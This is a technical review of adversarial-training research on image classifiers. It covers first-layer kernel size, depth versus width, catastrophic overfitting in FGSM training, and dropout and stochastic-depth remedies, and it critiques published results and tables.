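Training with 3×3 and 5×5 kernels ended in catastrophic overfitting. The 5×5 network had a higher natural accuracy than the standard network, so it would have looked better in a test without a multi-step attack.

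The team preferred 7×7 kernels because smaller ones give the first layer a smaller receptive field. That can't be the whole explanation, because patch stems trained normally with kernels that were even smaller or nearly the same size. In a patch stem, the kernel moves by its own width, so neighbouring kernels don't overlap. Overlap isn't the cause either, because when Peng and colleagues moved 4×4 kernels three, two or one cells at a time, robust accuracy rose with the overlap, from 32.41% to 33.20%.

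Max-pooling is a more likely cause. The two stems that failed combined a small kernel with max-pooling, whereas a patch replaces the whole stem, including the pooling. The standard networks that *RobArch* trained show the same pattern. ShuffleNet V2, which has a 3×3 first layer and max-pooling, ended with a natural accuracy of 49.99% and a robust accuracy of 0.01%. MobileNet V2, EfficientNet-B0 and the RegNets also start with 3×3 kernels but have no max-pooling after them, and none collapsed. These networks differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Training ResNet-50 with a 3×3 first layer and no max-pooling would test this explanation.

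Multi-step training would probably remove the problem, since catastrophic overfitting is mainly a failure of single-step training. The nearest test comes from Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, who used two-step attacks on ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network from 2022 with about as many weights as ResNet-50. They gave it a stem of two convolutional layers, varied the kernels in the first, and measured accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, the kind used in training, and under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which the network had not met:

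| First-layer kernels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5×5 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3×3 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

None of the three versions collapsed. The one with the smallest kernels scored 1.4 points lower under the attack used in training but much higher under the other two. These differences may come partly from initialization, because the new stems started from random weights while the rest of the network was already trained for ordinary classification. When Singh and colleagues trained the whole network normally before adversarial training, the 3×3 and 5×5 versions performed almost identically under every attack.

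The network with the 3×3 stem also didn't collapse in single-step training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4%, only 1.1 points lower than with two steps. So a small first-layer kernel doesn't always lead to collapse, even with single-step training. This network has no max-pooling either, but it also differs from ResNet-50 in its activation functions, normalization and starting weights.

If a designer can add a few thousand weights to the first layer, extra channels are again a better use of them than larger kernels. Widening ResNet-50's stem from 64 to 96 channels raised robust accuracy to 32.06%, compared with 31.19% for 9×9 kernels.

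### Deeper, narrower networks and where they fail

To compare depth with width directly, the *RobArch* team kept the weights between 25.2 and 25.7 million and made the network deeper and narrower in steps:

| Blocks per stage | Channels, first stage | Natural accuracy | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 768 | 54.28% | 41.16% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2-4-7-1 | 648 | 57.25% | 43.60% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
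| 4-6-10-1 | 576 | 57.08% | 44.18% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 512 | 57.24% | 44.69% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8-12-20-2 | 424 | 57.74% | 44.79% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10-16-26-2 | 376 | 61.36% | 44.92% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
| 20-32-52-4 | 272 | 55.76% | 43.28% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

Going from 8 blocks to 27 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by almost four points, in line with the preference for deep, narrow networks on CIFAR-10. Going to 42 blocks changed little. At 54 blocks robust accuracy fell sharply, which the team attributes to catastrophic overfitting. They advise deepening a network until this happens and then using any further weights to widen it.

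The collapse at 54 blocks was only partial. Natural accuracy and robust accuracy at 2/255 were the highest in the table, but the loss of robustness grew with the perturbation budget. A ResNet-50 trained at half the usual perturbation budget had almost the same accuracies, at 60.04% natural and 43.06%, 25.34% and 6.49% robust. The deep network may therefore have learned to weaken the single-step attack, so that it trained against perturbations only about half as harmful as intended.

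Depth alone doesn't explain the collapse. The 108-block network was twice as deep and much narrower, yet it didn't collapse. A 104-million-weight version of RobArch-M, with the same 54 blocks but more channels and a smooth activation function, reached 42.85%. The collapse may depend on an unlucky combination of depth, width and training run. One failed network is weak support for a rule about choosing depth, and the rule may not apply to multi-step training. The 108-block network is better evidence that narrowing itself hurts performance, because it ended 1.84 points below the 42-block network without any sign of collapse.

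Here too, networks with equal numbers of weights differed in computation. Singh and colleagues list 6.3 billion multiplications per image for RobArch-S and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. With multi-step training, RobArch-S reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 reached 34.96%, so the gain of 9.18 points came with about 50% more computation.

### ConvNeXt and the effect of the training recipe

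ConvNeXt uses depthwise convolution, in which each filter is applied to a single channel, so its 7×7 kernels need few weights. A 7×7 depthwise layer with 96 channels has 49 × 96 = 4,704 weights, compared with 451,584 for an ordinary convolution. Separate 1×1 layers mix the channels. The 7×7 filters in ConvNeXt-T hold about 325,000 of its 28.6 million weights, so changing them to 3×3 would shrink the network by less than 1%. Kernel size comparisons in ConvNeXt are therefore almost free of the confounding by weight count that affects the ResNet-50 results.

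ConvNeXt did badly in the *RobArch* team's single-step screening. ConvNeXt-T reached a natural accuracy of 21.35% and a robust accuracy of 10.51%, far below ResNet-50. The team suspected the training settings, since such networks normally need a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate. They were probably right. Singh and colleagues trained the same network with two-step attacks and improved the recipe in stages, with these results under AutoAttack at 4/255:

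| Training of ConvNeXt-T | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Starting from an ordinarily trained network | 69.4% | 41.6% |
| With heavy data augmentation as well | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| For 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% |

The recipe alone added 11.5 points, nearly three times what 7×7 kernels had added to ResNet-50. It left ConvNeXt-T about 4.5 points above RobArch-S, but this gap may not be due to ConvNeXt's kernels, because RobArch-S had no such recipe and beat the first version of ConvNeXt-T by seven points. Training RobArch-S in the same way could narrow or reverse the gap.

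The screening failure also casts doubt on advice drawn from changing one component at a time. ResNet-50 has three activation functions per block, and when the team cut them to one, robust accuracy fell to between 22% and 28%. Yet ConvNeXt, which also has only one per block, became one of the most robust networks on ImageNet. A design choice that hurts one network under one training recipe can work well in another, and this may also be true of large kernels.

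Singh and colleagues did not vary the 7×7 kernels in ConvNeXt's blocks, but one of their comparisons bears on whether a network benefits from a wider view. A vision transformer (ViT) and isotropic ConvNeXt-S both divide the image into a 14×14 grid of patches. ViT uses attention, which lets every patch draw directly on every other, while isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses 7×7 depthwise convolutions. With the full recipe and nearly the same number of weights, robust accuracy was 44.04% for ViT-S and 44.22% for isotropic ConvNeXt-S, so access to the whole grid at once gave no advantage. When both networks had a convolutional stem, however, robust accuracy was 48.08% for the transformer and 45.90% for the convolutional network. A larger kernel might not bring the same gain, because attention also differs from convolution in changing its weights with the image.

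Results continued to improve with larger ConvNeXts. ConvNeXt-B, with a convolutional stem and 89 million weights, reached 56.28% after three-step training, well above the 48.92% that Singh and colleagues list for RobArch-L, which has 104 million weights. Swin-B, a transformer that uses attention within small windows, reached 56.16% in other researchers' work. Because ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B scored almost the same, it is hard to credit the result to convolution, let alone to 7×7 kernels.

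When Singh and colleagues tested the two-step version of ConvNeXt-B on larger images than it had trained on, its accuracy under attack rose from 56.1% at 224×224 to 57.3% at 256×256, although the attacker could change more pixels. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images reduced robustness, but a larger copy of an ImageNet photograph usually keeps more of the original's detail. The kernels stayed the same size and so covered a smaller share of each map, which means that limited coverage was not holding the network back, at least at this resolution. The benefit was smaller at a budget of 8/255, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points at 320×320.

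More recent results still rank ConvNeXt near the top, but they don't isolate the effect of its kernel size. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks networks after adversarial fine-tuning on new tasks. For full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, both robustly pre-trained on ImageNet, take the top four places, each appearing twice with different training methods. ConvNeXt-T comes first, but ResNet-50, which has 3×3 kernels, comes second, and the larger ConvNeXt-B ranks ninth at best. In this ranking, robust pre-training seems to matter more than kernel size or the number of weights.

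*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ConvNeXt-L as one of its robust ImageNet classifiers. The network has 198 million weights and an accuracy of roughly 60% under attack. In February 2025, seven of the top 24 models on the RobustBench leaderboard were ConvNeXt-L, the transformer Swin-L, smaller versions of these two, or networks built on them.

### Very large kernels without adversarial training

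A separate line of work makes stronger claims for large kernels. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied RepLKNet, which has kernels as large as 31×31, after ordinary training. It measured robustness mostly on unusual images that were not altered to attack the network: ImageNet-A (unmodified photographs that other classifiers get wrong), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and similar damage).

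Kernel size had a large effect on these tests. When Chen and colleagues replaced RepLKNet's large kernels with 3×3 ones and repeated the training, accuracy fell from 29.4% to 14.6% on ImageNet-A and from 49.2% to 39.1% on ImageNet-C. They also trained ConvNeXt-T with five kernel sizes:

| Kernel size | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4% | 5.20% | 28.87% |
| 7×7 | 80.7% | 7.76% | 29.86% |
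| 13×13 | 81.3% | 9.89% | 30.97% |
| 31×31 | 81.4% | 10.20% | 31.34% |
| 51×51 | 81.6% | 10.71% | 31.77% |

Most of the gain had appeared by the time kernels reached 13×13, where the depthwise filters hold only about 1.1 million weights, compared with the 17 million they would hold at 51×51. Extra capacity therefore can't explain much of the early gain, which makes this a cleaner test of kernel size than the one on ResNet-50. Neither comparison included an adversarial attack, so the results don't show how kernel size affects adversarial robustness.

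Chen and colleagues attacked the original RepLKNet and found it more robust than ResNet-50 and ViT, but their attacks were weak. In the main comparison, they used only five PGD steps and budgets of at most about 2/255, half the usual one for ImageNet. Under FGSM, RepLKNet kept an accuracy of 35.7% at a budget of 0.3, nearly 40 times their largest PGD budget. Because the network had no adversarial training, damaging perturbations probably existed but FGSM's single, very long step missed them. In a third test, they attacked the convolutional networks with images designed to fool a ViT. At the smallest budget, the attack succeeded on 39.2% of images for RepLKNet and 47.7% for ResNet-50, but an attacker with access to RepLKNet's own gradients would do better.

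Large kernels also help ordinary networks handle random noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that ResNet-50s with larger first-layer kernels classified noisy images more accurately on five small datasets, and proves that the noise energy passing through the first layer falls with the square of the kernel size. For example, if each pixel has independent noise of typical size σ, a filter that averages a k×k patch reduces the noise to σ/k, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Going from 3×3 to 7×7 cuts the noise from σ/3 to σ/7.

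An attacker can choose errors that don't cancel when a kernel averages a patch. Raising every pixel in the patch by ε raises the average by exactly ε, whether the patch is 3×3 or 7×7. A larger kernel can therefore make a network much more resistant to noise without making it more resistant to an attack within the same budget.

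## Dropout in single-step and multi-step adversarial training

Dropout prepares a network for randomly missing activations, much as training on noisy images prepares it for random noise. An attacker's changes are not random, and dropout alone did little against them in the earliest tests. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, concluded that dropout, pretraining and averaging several models do not significantly reduce a network's vulnerability.

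"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports that, on MNIST, adversarial training regularises a network more than dropout alone. A network trained with dropout misclassified 0.94% of unperturbed test digits, and adding FGSM examples to its training lowered this to 0.84%. With layers of 1,600 units instead of 240, the network trained without adversarial examples overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. Adversarial training lowered this to an average of 0.78% over five runs.

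Adversarial training reduced the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this is little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. FGSM examples made on the original network caused an error of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples made on the trained network itself. Examples made using a network's own gradients should cause more errors than examples made on another network, so the difference is a weak early sign that FGSM was no longer finding the most damaging perturbations.

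*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also found no clear benefit from dropout alone, in network-intrusion detection rather than image classification. It compared detectors trained without dropout to detectors trained with a dropout rate of 0.5. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against some of the dropout models, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

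### How single-step training collapses

Dropout might still help in adversarial training, especially with single-step attacks, because the catastrophic overfitting they can cause is a kind of overfitting.

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, averaged over many images. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In a ResNet18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, training collapsed around epoch 23. Until then, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was almost as effective as PGD's many steps. At the collapse, the alignment dropped sharply,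 accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed a similar collapse batch by batch, restarting their network from epoch 12, just before it happened:

1. For the first 140 batches, the network was robust, and longer FGSM perturbations did more damage than shorter ones.
2. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD fell to zero. FGSM perturbations of every length they tried became less effective.
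3. After batch 392, the loss gradients grew quickly, and perturbations with only about 20% of the full FGSM length did the most damage.

By the end, a new decision boundary had formed close to the original image. A short step along the FGSM direction crossed it into a wrong class, but the full step ended back in the correct class.

This change lowers the training loss because that loss is computed only at the end of the attack step. Suppose the loss on an image rises steadily from 0.5 at the original to 1.5 at the full FGSM perturbation. If the loss surface changes so that the loss climbs to 3 a fifth of the way along and then drops to 0.1 at the end, the training loss falls from 1.5 to 0.1, even though the network has become easier to fool. Later training steps don't correct this because the full-length attack still skips the peak.

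Single-step DeepFool, which adjusts the length of the perturbation to each image, has the same weakness as FGSM. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with it, the network also collapsed, but in a different way. The perturbations became too short to be useful, and no new boundary appeared along the attack's direction.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a feedback loop behind the collapse, in a chapter first published as a paper in 2023. Some of the examples that a single-step attack produces are "abnormal", meaning that they fail to mislead the network. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which makes the attack produce more of them. In random-start FGSM training at a budget of 16/255, the collapse came at the ninth epoch. A penalty that suppresses abnormal examples prevented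 it, which is better evidence than the timing alone that these examples contribute to the collapse.

Why training takes this route is less certain. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested one explanation by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training did not collapse on the original images, but it did when the added patterns were about as strong as the budget. Much weaker patterns had no effect, and much stronger ones were enough on their own to classify the images robustly.

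At a budget of 6/255, the network used both the image content and the patterns before the collapse, but only the patterns afterwards. With PGD training, the network used both throughout. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a shortcut that lets the network rely on features that are easy to learn but fragile. The experiment shows that such features can cause a collapse, but it is harder to show that they do so in unmodified images, where nobody can list the fragile features in advance.

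### The loss ratio on MNIST

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, studied the same failure at about the time Wong and colleagues named it. They treated it as overfitting to single-step examples and tracked it with a simple ratio:

R_ε = loss on the perturbed images / loss on the same images unperturbed

If the loss is 0.2 on the original images and 0.6 on the perturbed ones, R_ε is 3. If the perturbed loss is 0.1 instead, R_ε is 0.5, which means the attack has made the images easier to classify.

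The experiment used LeNet+, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With FGSM training, R_ε rose at first, then fell rapidly, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 iterations. With PGD training, it rose and then levelled off.

To check that this was overfitting, Vivek and Babu kept a validation set of adversarial digits generated with a separate, normally trained network. The network in training could not weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients. Its loss on them started to rise when R_ε started to fall, so it was becoming less robust to perturbations made without its gradients. They saw the same rise in validation loss with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

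A ratio below 1 proves that the training attack has failed, but the attack can still be weak when the ratio is above 1. For example, if the loss is 0.1 on the original images, 0.3 under FGSM and 2 under PGD, R_ε for FGSM is 3, even though FGSM raises the loss far less than PGD does. R_ε is also an average, so a batch can contain many of Lin's abnormal examples before the ratio drops below 1.

### Placing and scheduling the dropout

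Earlier researchers tried dropout in single-step training and found no significant gain in robustness. They placed dropout only after the fully connected layers, as is typical. In LeNet+, this means one dropout layer after the 1,024 fully connected units and none after the two convolutional layers.

Vivek and Babu compared the typical arrangement with dropout after every non-linear layer, including convolutional ones, and tested the networks with 40-step PGD. The typical arrangement gave little robustness at any dropout rate. With dropout throughout the network, robustness rose with the rate, peaked at 0.4, and then fell along with natural accuracy. In ordinary training, neither arrangement made a significant difference.

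They conclude that preventing this kind of overfitting takes heavy dropout in all layers, but their experiment doesn't isolate the reason. One plausible reason is that the convolutional layers process the perturbation first. If their filters learn to recognise the regular pattern that FGSM produces, dropout near the output is too late to interfere. Dropout after a convolutional layer usually removes whole channels, so the network can't depend on any one filter to detect the pattern.

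Results in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* fit this explanation. Catastrophic overfitting occurred even in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, and one filter was enough to make the loss highly non-linear around an image. A more direct test would apply dropout only after the convolutional layers, but Vivek and Babu compared only the two arrangements.

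Choosing a fixed rate is awkward, because too little dropout allows the overfitting, too much prevents the network from fitting the data, and the best value depends on the network. Vivek and Babu therefore start with a high rate and lower it in a straight line to zero:

dropout rate = max( 0, P × (1 − iteration / (r × total iterations)) )

P is the starting dropout rate, and r is the fraction of training after which dropout ends. On CIFAR-10, P and r were both 0.5 and training lasted 100 epochs, so the rate was 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 25 and zero from epoch 50. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training lasted 50 epochs and the rate started at 0.8. It reached zero after half of training on MNIST and after three quarters on Fashion-MNIST.

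The schedule puts the heaviest dropout early, when the learning rate is high and the network can quickly overfit to single-step examples. On MNIST, robustness fell if the dropout ended before the halfway point or if the starting dropout rate was above 0.8. Vivek and Babu attribute the latter drop to underfitting.

### Results of the dropout schedule

They used LeNet+ on the two MNIST-style datasets and a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The PGD tests had 40 steps on the first two datasets and seven on CIFAR-10:

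| Dataset and budget | Training | Natural accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | FGSM | 99.34% | 89.04% | 0.17% |
| | FGSM with dropout schedule | 98.89% | 94.78% | 88.51% |
| | PGD | 98.41% | 95.56% | 92.08% |
| | TRADES | 98.70% | 96.30% | 95.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | FGSM | 90.45% | 83.43% | 16.65% |
| | FGSM with dropout schedule | 85.21% | 75.81% | 69.51% |
| | PGD | 84.55% | 77.30% | 75.18% |
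| | TRADES | 86.69% | 80.39% | 78.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.09% |
| | FGSM with dropout schedule | 82.01% | 51.99% | 45.66% |
| | PGD | 85.70% | 53.96% | 47.23% |
| | TRADES | 87.20% | 56.34% | 50.03% |

The dropout schedule prevented the collapse on all three datasets and took much less time than PGD training. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took about 187 seconds, compared with 159 for plain FGSM training and 820 for PGD training, so 100 epochs took a little over 5 hours instead of almost 23 with PGD.

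Vivek and Babu are generous in describing their results as on par with multi-step training. On Fashion-MNIST, their method was 5.7 points behind PGD training, about four times its standard deviation over three runs. On CIFAR-10, the gap was only 1.6 points, but the PGD baseline was weak. Its 47.23% is close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had at the end of training, so robust overfitting had probably removed much of the baseline's robustness.

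Vivek and Babu's comparison with plain FGSM training also changes both dropout and the mix of images in each batch. The plain version replaced only part of each batch with adversarial images, whereas the dropout version trained on adversarial images alone. The mix is unlikely to explain the whole difference in results, because Wong and colleagues' FGSM training used only adversarial images and still collapsed on CIFAR-10 without dropout.

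Further tests suggest that the robustness is real. Accuracy on all three datasets fell slightly as the number of PGD steps increased, then levelled off, and it reached zero at very large perturbation budgets. Attacks that used the network's own gradients lowered accuracy more than examples generated on other networks. The CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM showed the opposite pattern, with an accuracy of 98.54% on its own FGSM examples but 78.70% on examples from a VGG-11.

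The dropout network compares less favorably with the PGD-trained network under the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation length was 0.71 for the dropout network, 0.88 for the PGD-trained network and only 0.10 for the network trained with plain FGSM. The dropout network's average was 16% to 19% shorter than the PGD-trained network's on all three datasets.

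Vivek and Babu did not run AutoAttack, and no later AutoAttack result for their method appears to have been published. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy by a few more points than PGD does. Their PGD test also used only seven steps, which was few even by the standards of 2020, so 45.66% is probably somewhat too high.

### Random starts, gradient alignment and noise

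Other remedies for catastrophic overfitting don't use dropout. The simplest is Wong and colleagues' random start, which they thought worked by making the training perturbations more diverse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tested this by forcing every PGD training perturbation to change each colour value by exactly ±ε, the maximum allowed. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so diversity was not essential.

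The paper's own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. With a step of size α, a random start and clipping to the budget, the typical change per colour value is at most

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

For the recommended step of 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7 levels at a budget of 8. Plain FGSM always moves by the full 8 levels. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the loss is nearly linear. If that is all a random start does, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work equally well, and it did, as the second and third rows of this table show:

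| Training on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Network | PGD test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, stopped early | ResNet18 | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 36.35% |
| FGSM with a step of 7/255, stopped early | ResNet18 | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 45.35% |
| FGSM with random start, stopped early | ResNet18 | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 45.60% |
| FGSM with random start, no clipping | ResNet18 | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 47.56% |
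| FGSM with dropout schedule | WRN-28-10 | 7 steps, no restarts reported | 45.66% |
| Ten-step PGD | ResNet18 | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 50.48% |

The fourth row, from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, is hard to reconcile with the explanation by length. They added a random start but did not clip the result back to the budget. If the step is ε and the random start is unrelated to the gradient's sign, the typical change is then about 9.2 levels, compared with 6.5 with clipping. The longer perturbations worked better in their setting. Random-start FGSM with clipping reached 43.57% at 8/255 and collapsed at larger budgets, while the version without clipping worked up to 11/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues cite another method, N-FGSM, that also avoids the collapse with larger perturbations. Length evidently matters for plain FGSM, but it can't be the whole explanation.

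The table has no comparison of dropout and random starts on the same network. Vivek and Babu used a much larger network and a weaker test attack, yet got almost the same accuracy as random-start FGSM on a ResNet18. This suggests that dropout scheduling is less effective than random starts at this budget, although the training schedules also differed.

A remedy would be most useful at larger perturbation budgets. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, FGSM training worked up to 6/255 without random starts and up to 9/255 with them. Beyond those budgets, robust accuracy was zero unless training stopped early. Even with early stopping, random-start training at 16/255 reached only 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli point out that nobody had shown whether the dropout schedule works at larger budgets on CIFAR-10,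 and worry that dropout after every layer could cause underfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* proposes GradAlign, which keeps the loss nearly linear within the budget by adding a penalty that grows as gradient alignment falls. Of the fast methods tested in the paper, only GradAlign avoided the collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and its results were close to those of ten-step PGD training. However, the penalty requires additional computation.

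Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, looked for a method that needed less computation. They first aligned the network's raw outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and worked better than GradAlign. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the random noise added to the images. This noise changes the image before the attack begins, whereas the noise in a random start counts as part of the perturbation. It helps by changing how single-step training behaves. Noise alone is not a defence, since Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits and FGSM still fooled them on 86% to 90% of test digits.

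Keeping gradients smooth remains useful in recent methods. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) combines a smoothness term with perturbation budgets and training labels that vary between images. Leaving out the smoothness term gave the highest natural accuracy, 84.55%, but noticeably lowered robust accuracy. Lin prevents the collapse by perturbing the weights during training to disrupt the shortcuts. Dropout's main advantage over these alternatives is that it adds little computation and is already part of most software.

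### Dropout with multi-step training

Multi-step training rarely collapses, so dropout has a different job there, which is to limit robust overfitting. Vivek and Babu did not report a WideResNet trained with both PGD and their dropout. The most useful evidence comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which compared training with and without dropout on SVHN, at a dropout rate of 0.5, and on CIFAR-10, at a rate of 0.2. The budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, and the test was ten-step PGD:

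| Training | SVHN, no dropout | SVHN, dropout | CIFAR-10, no dropout | CIFAR-10, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.66% | 1.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 54.17% | 57.90% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| Robust self-training | 51.39% | 55.22% | 41.75% | 40.24% |
| TRADES, λ = 3 | 54.37% | 62.41% | 46.63% | 49.01% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 58.12% | 63.24% | 48.58% | 52.32% |

Robust self-training combines the natural loss with the loss under attack, and in this experiment it used only labelled images. Dropout helped all four robust methods on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it helped only TRADES, and the gain was larger with the heavier penalty. Dropout again gave no robustness without adversarial training. The weaker results on CIFAR-10 may come from the dataset or from the lower dropout rate, since the experiment changed both.

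*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* emphasises that dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, but a narrower gap is not always an improvement. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout cut the gap from 49.94 points to 44.05 by lowering robust accuracy on the training data from 93.45% to 87.12%. Robust accuracy on the test data also fell slightly. Dropout clearly helped TRADES with λ = 6, but even there, 12.4 of the 16.2 points by which the gap shrank came from a worse fit to the training data.

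Dropout also had a mixed effect on smoothness, measured as the largest change in output relative to the change in input, averaged over test images. On CIFAR-10, dropout lowered this measure from 13.05 to 8.13 for TRADES with λ = 6 but raised it from 26.23 to 31.59 for PGD training. Smoothness and robust accuracy moved in the same direction in both cases. This fits the idea that dropout works better when the loss already penalises changes in the prediction, but the experiment doesn't show why.

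The table gives one figure per setting and no spread between runs, so the losses of 0.4 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance. The lack of a comparison with early stopping matters more. Without dropout, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its unperturbed training images correctly, and its robust accuracy was more than twice as high on the training data as on the test data, so it was probably far past its peak. Rice and colleagues gained 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 by keeping the best checkpoint, more than twice the largest gain from dropout here, and dropout might add little if training stops at the right time.

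Boldyrev, Ratnikov and Sheveley (2025), in *Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model*, state that dropout either left robustness unchanged or made it unpredictable. By robustness, they mean that a network reaches a similar test loss each time it is retrained from new starting weights and a new sample of data. They did not attack their networks, so the finding has no direct bearing on adversarial training. Their networks had at most 24,000 weights and estimated the energy and position of simulated particles from 15×15 grids of detector readings. The remark about dropout summarises preliminary experiments, and the paper gives no figures or number of runs for them.

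### Stochastic depth in a vision transformer

Stochastic depth applies the idea of dropout to whole blocks. During training, the network randomly skips some blocks and passes their input straight on to the next. Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, tried this with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks. They started from pretrained weights and trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 150 epochs without data augmentation. One version skipped blocks at rates that rose linearly to 10%. Their own version used

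skip rate of block l = 1 − κ^(l/12), with κ = 0.7

| ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Natural accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack, lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stochastic depth | 91.00% | 46.5% | 30.4% | 28.5% |
| Linear schedule | 89.27% | 44.5% | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Their schedule | 90.88% | 49.2% | 33.1% | 31.1% |

Their schedule gained 2.6 points under AutoAttack, and the linear schedule lost 4.4 points, although the paper's text describes the linear schedule as an improvement. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so both changes could be partly due to chance.

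The baseline's accuracy of 28.5% under AutoAttack is a larger reason for doubt. Nayal and colleagues do not describe any adversarial training, and ordinarily trained networks have almost no robustness at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, such networks scored 0.03% under PGD in Vivek and Babu's paper and 0.00% in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Either Nayal and colleagues' training included adversarial examples that their paper doesn't mention, or the attacks were weaker than stated.

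The theory behind the schedule also has a mistake. Nayal and colleagues wanted to limit the Lipschitz constant by skipping the blocks that contribute most to it. If a block can double a change in its input and training skips it 10% of the time, it multiplies the change by up to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on average. Their formula swaps the two probabilities and gives 1.1. The schedule also didn't lower the average local Lipschitz value measured on the trained networks, which was 0.0119 with the schedule and 0.0111 without stochastic depth.

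The skip rates are also unclear. The formula gives 2.9% for the first block, 16% for the sixth and 30% for the last, but the paper lists 2.5%, 4.3% and 9.9%. At the formula's rates, the network would skip about 17% of its blocks on average, yet the reported computation per image falls by 75%. Normally a network runs all its blocks at test time, which saves no computation. The network may therefore still have been skipping blocks during the tests, which could have made the attacks look less successful than they should.

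### Dropout left on at test time

A gradient-based attacker needs the gradients of the network that will classify the image. If dropout stays on, each run uses a different random set of activations, so the attacker computes the gradient on a different thinned network from the one that classifies the image.

To see how much this can weaken FGSM, suppose the average gradient for each pixel value has size 0.2, and the random choice of activations adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A gradient from a single run then has the correct sign for only 58% of the pixel values. The wrong changes cancel most of the correct ones, so if the loss is nearly linear, the attack raises it only about 16% as much as it would with every sign correct.

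The damaging perturbation still exists, and the attacker can find it by averaging gradients. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the noise by a factor of ten, which gives the correct sign for 98% of the pixel values and about 95% of the possible rise in loss. The attack is slower because each step takes 100 gradient computations, but the network's average prediction is no more stable than before. Robust accuracy measured with one gradient per step would mostly reflect noise in the attacker's gradient estimates.

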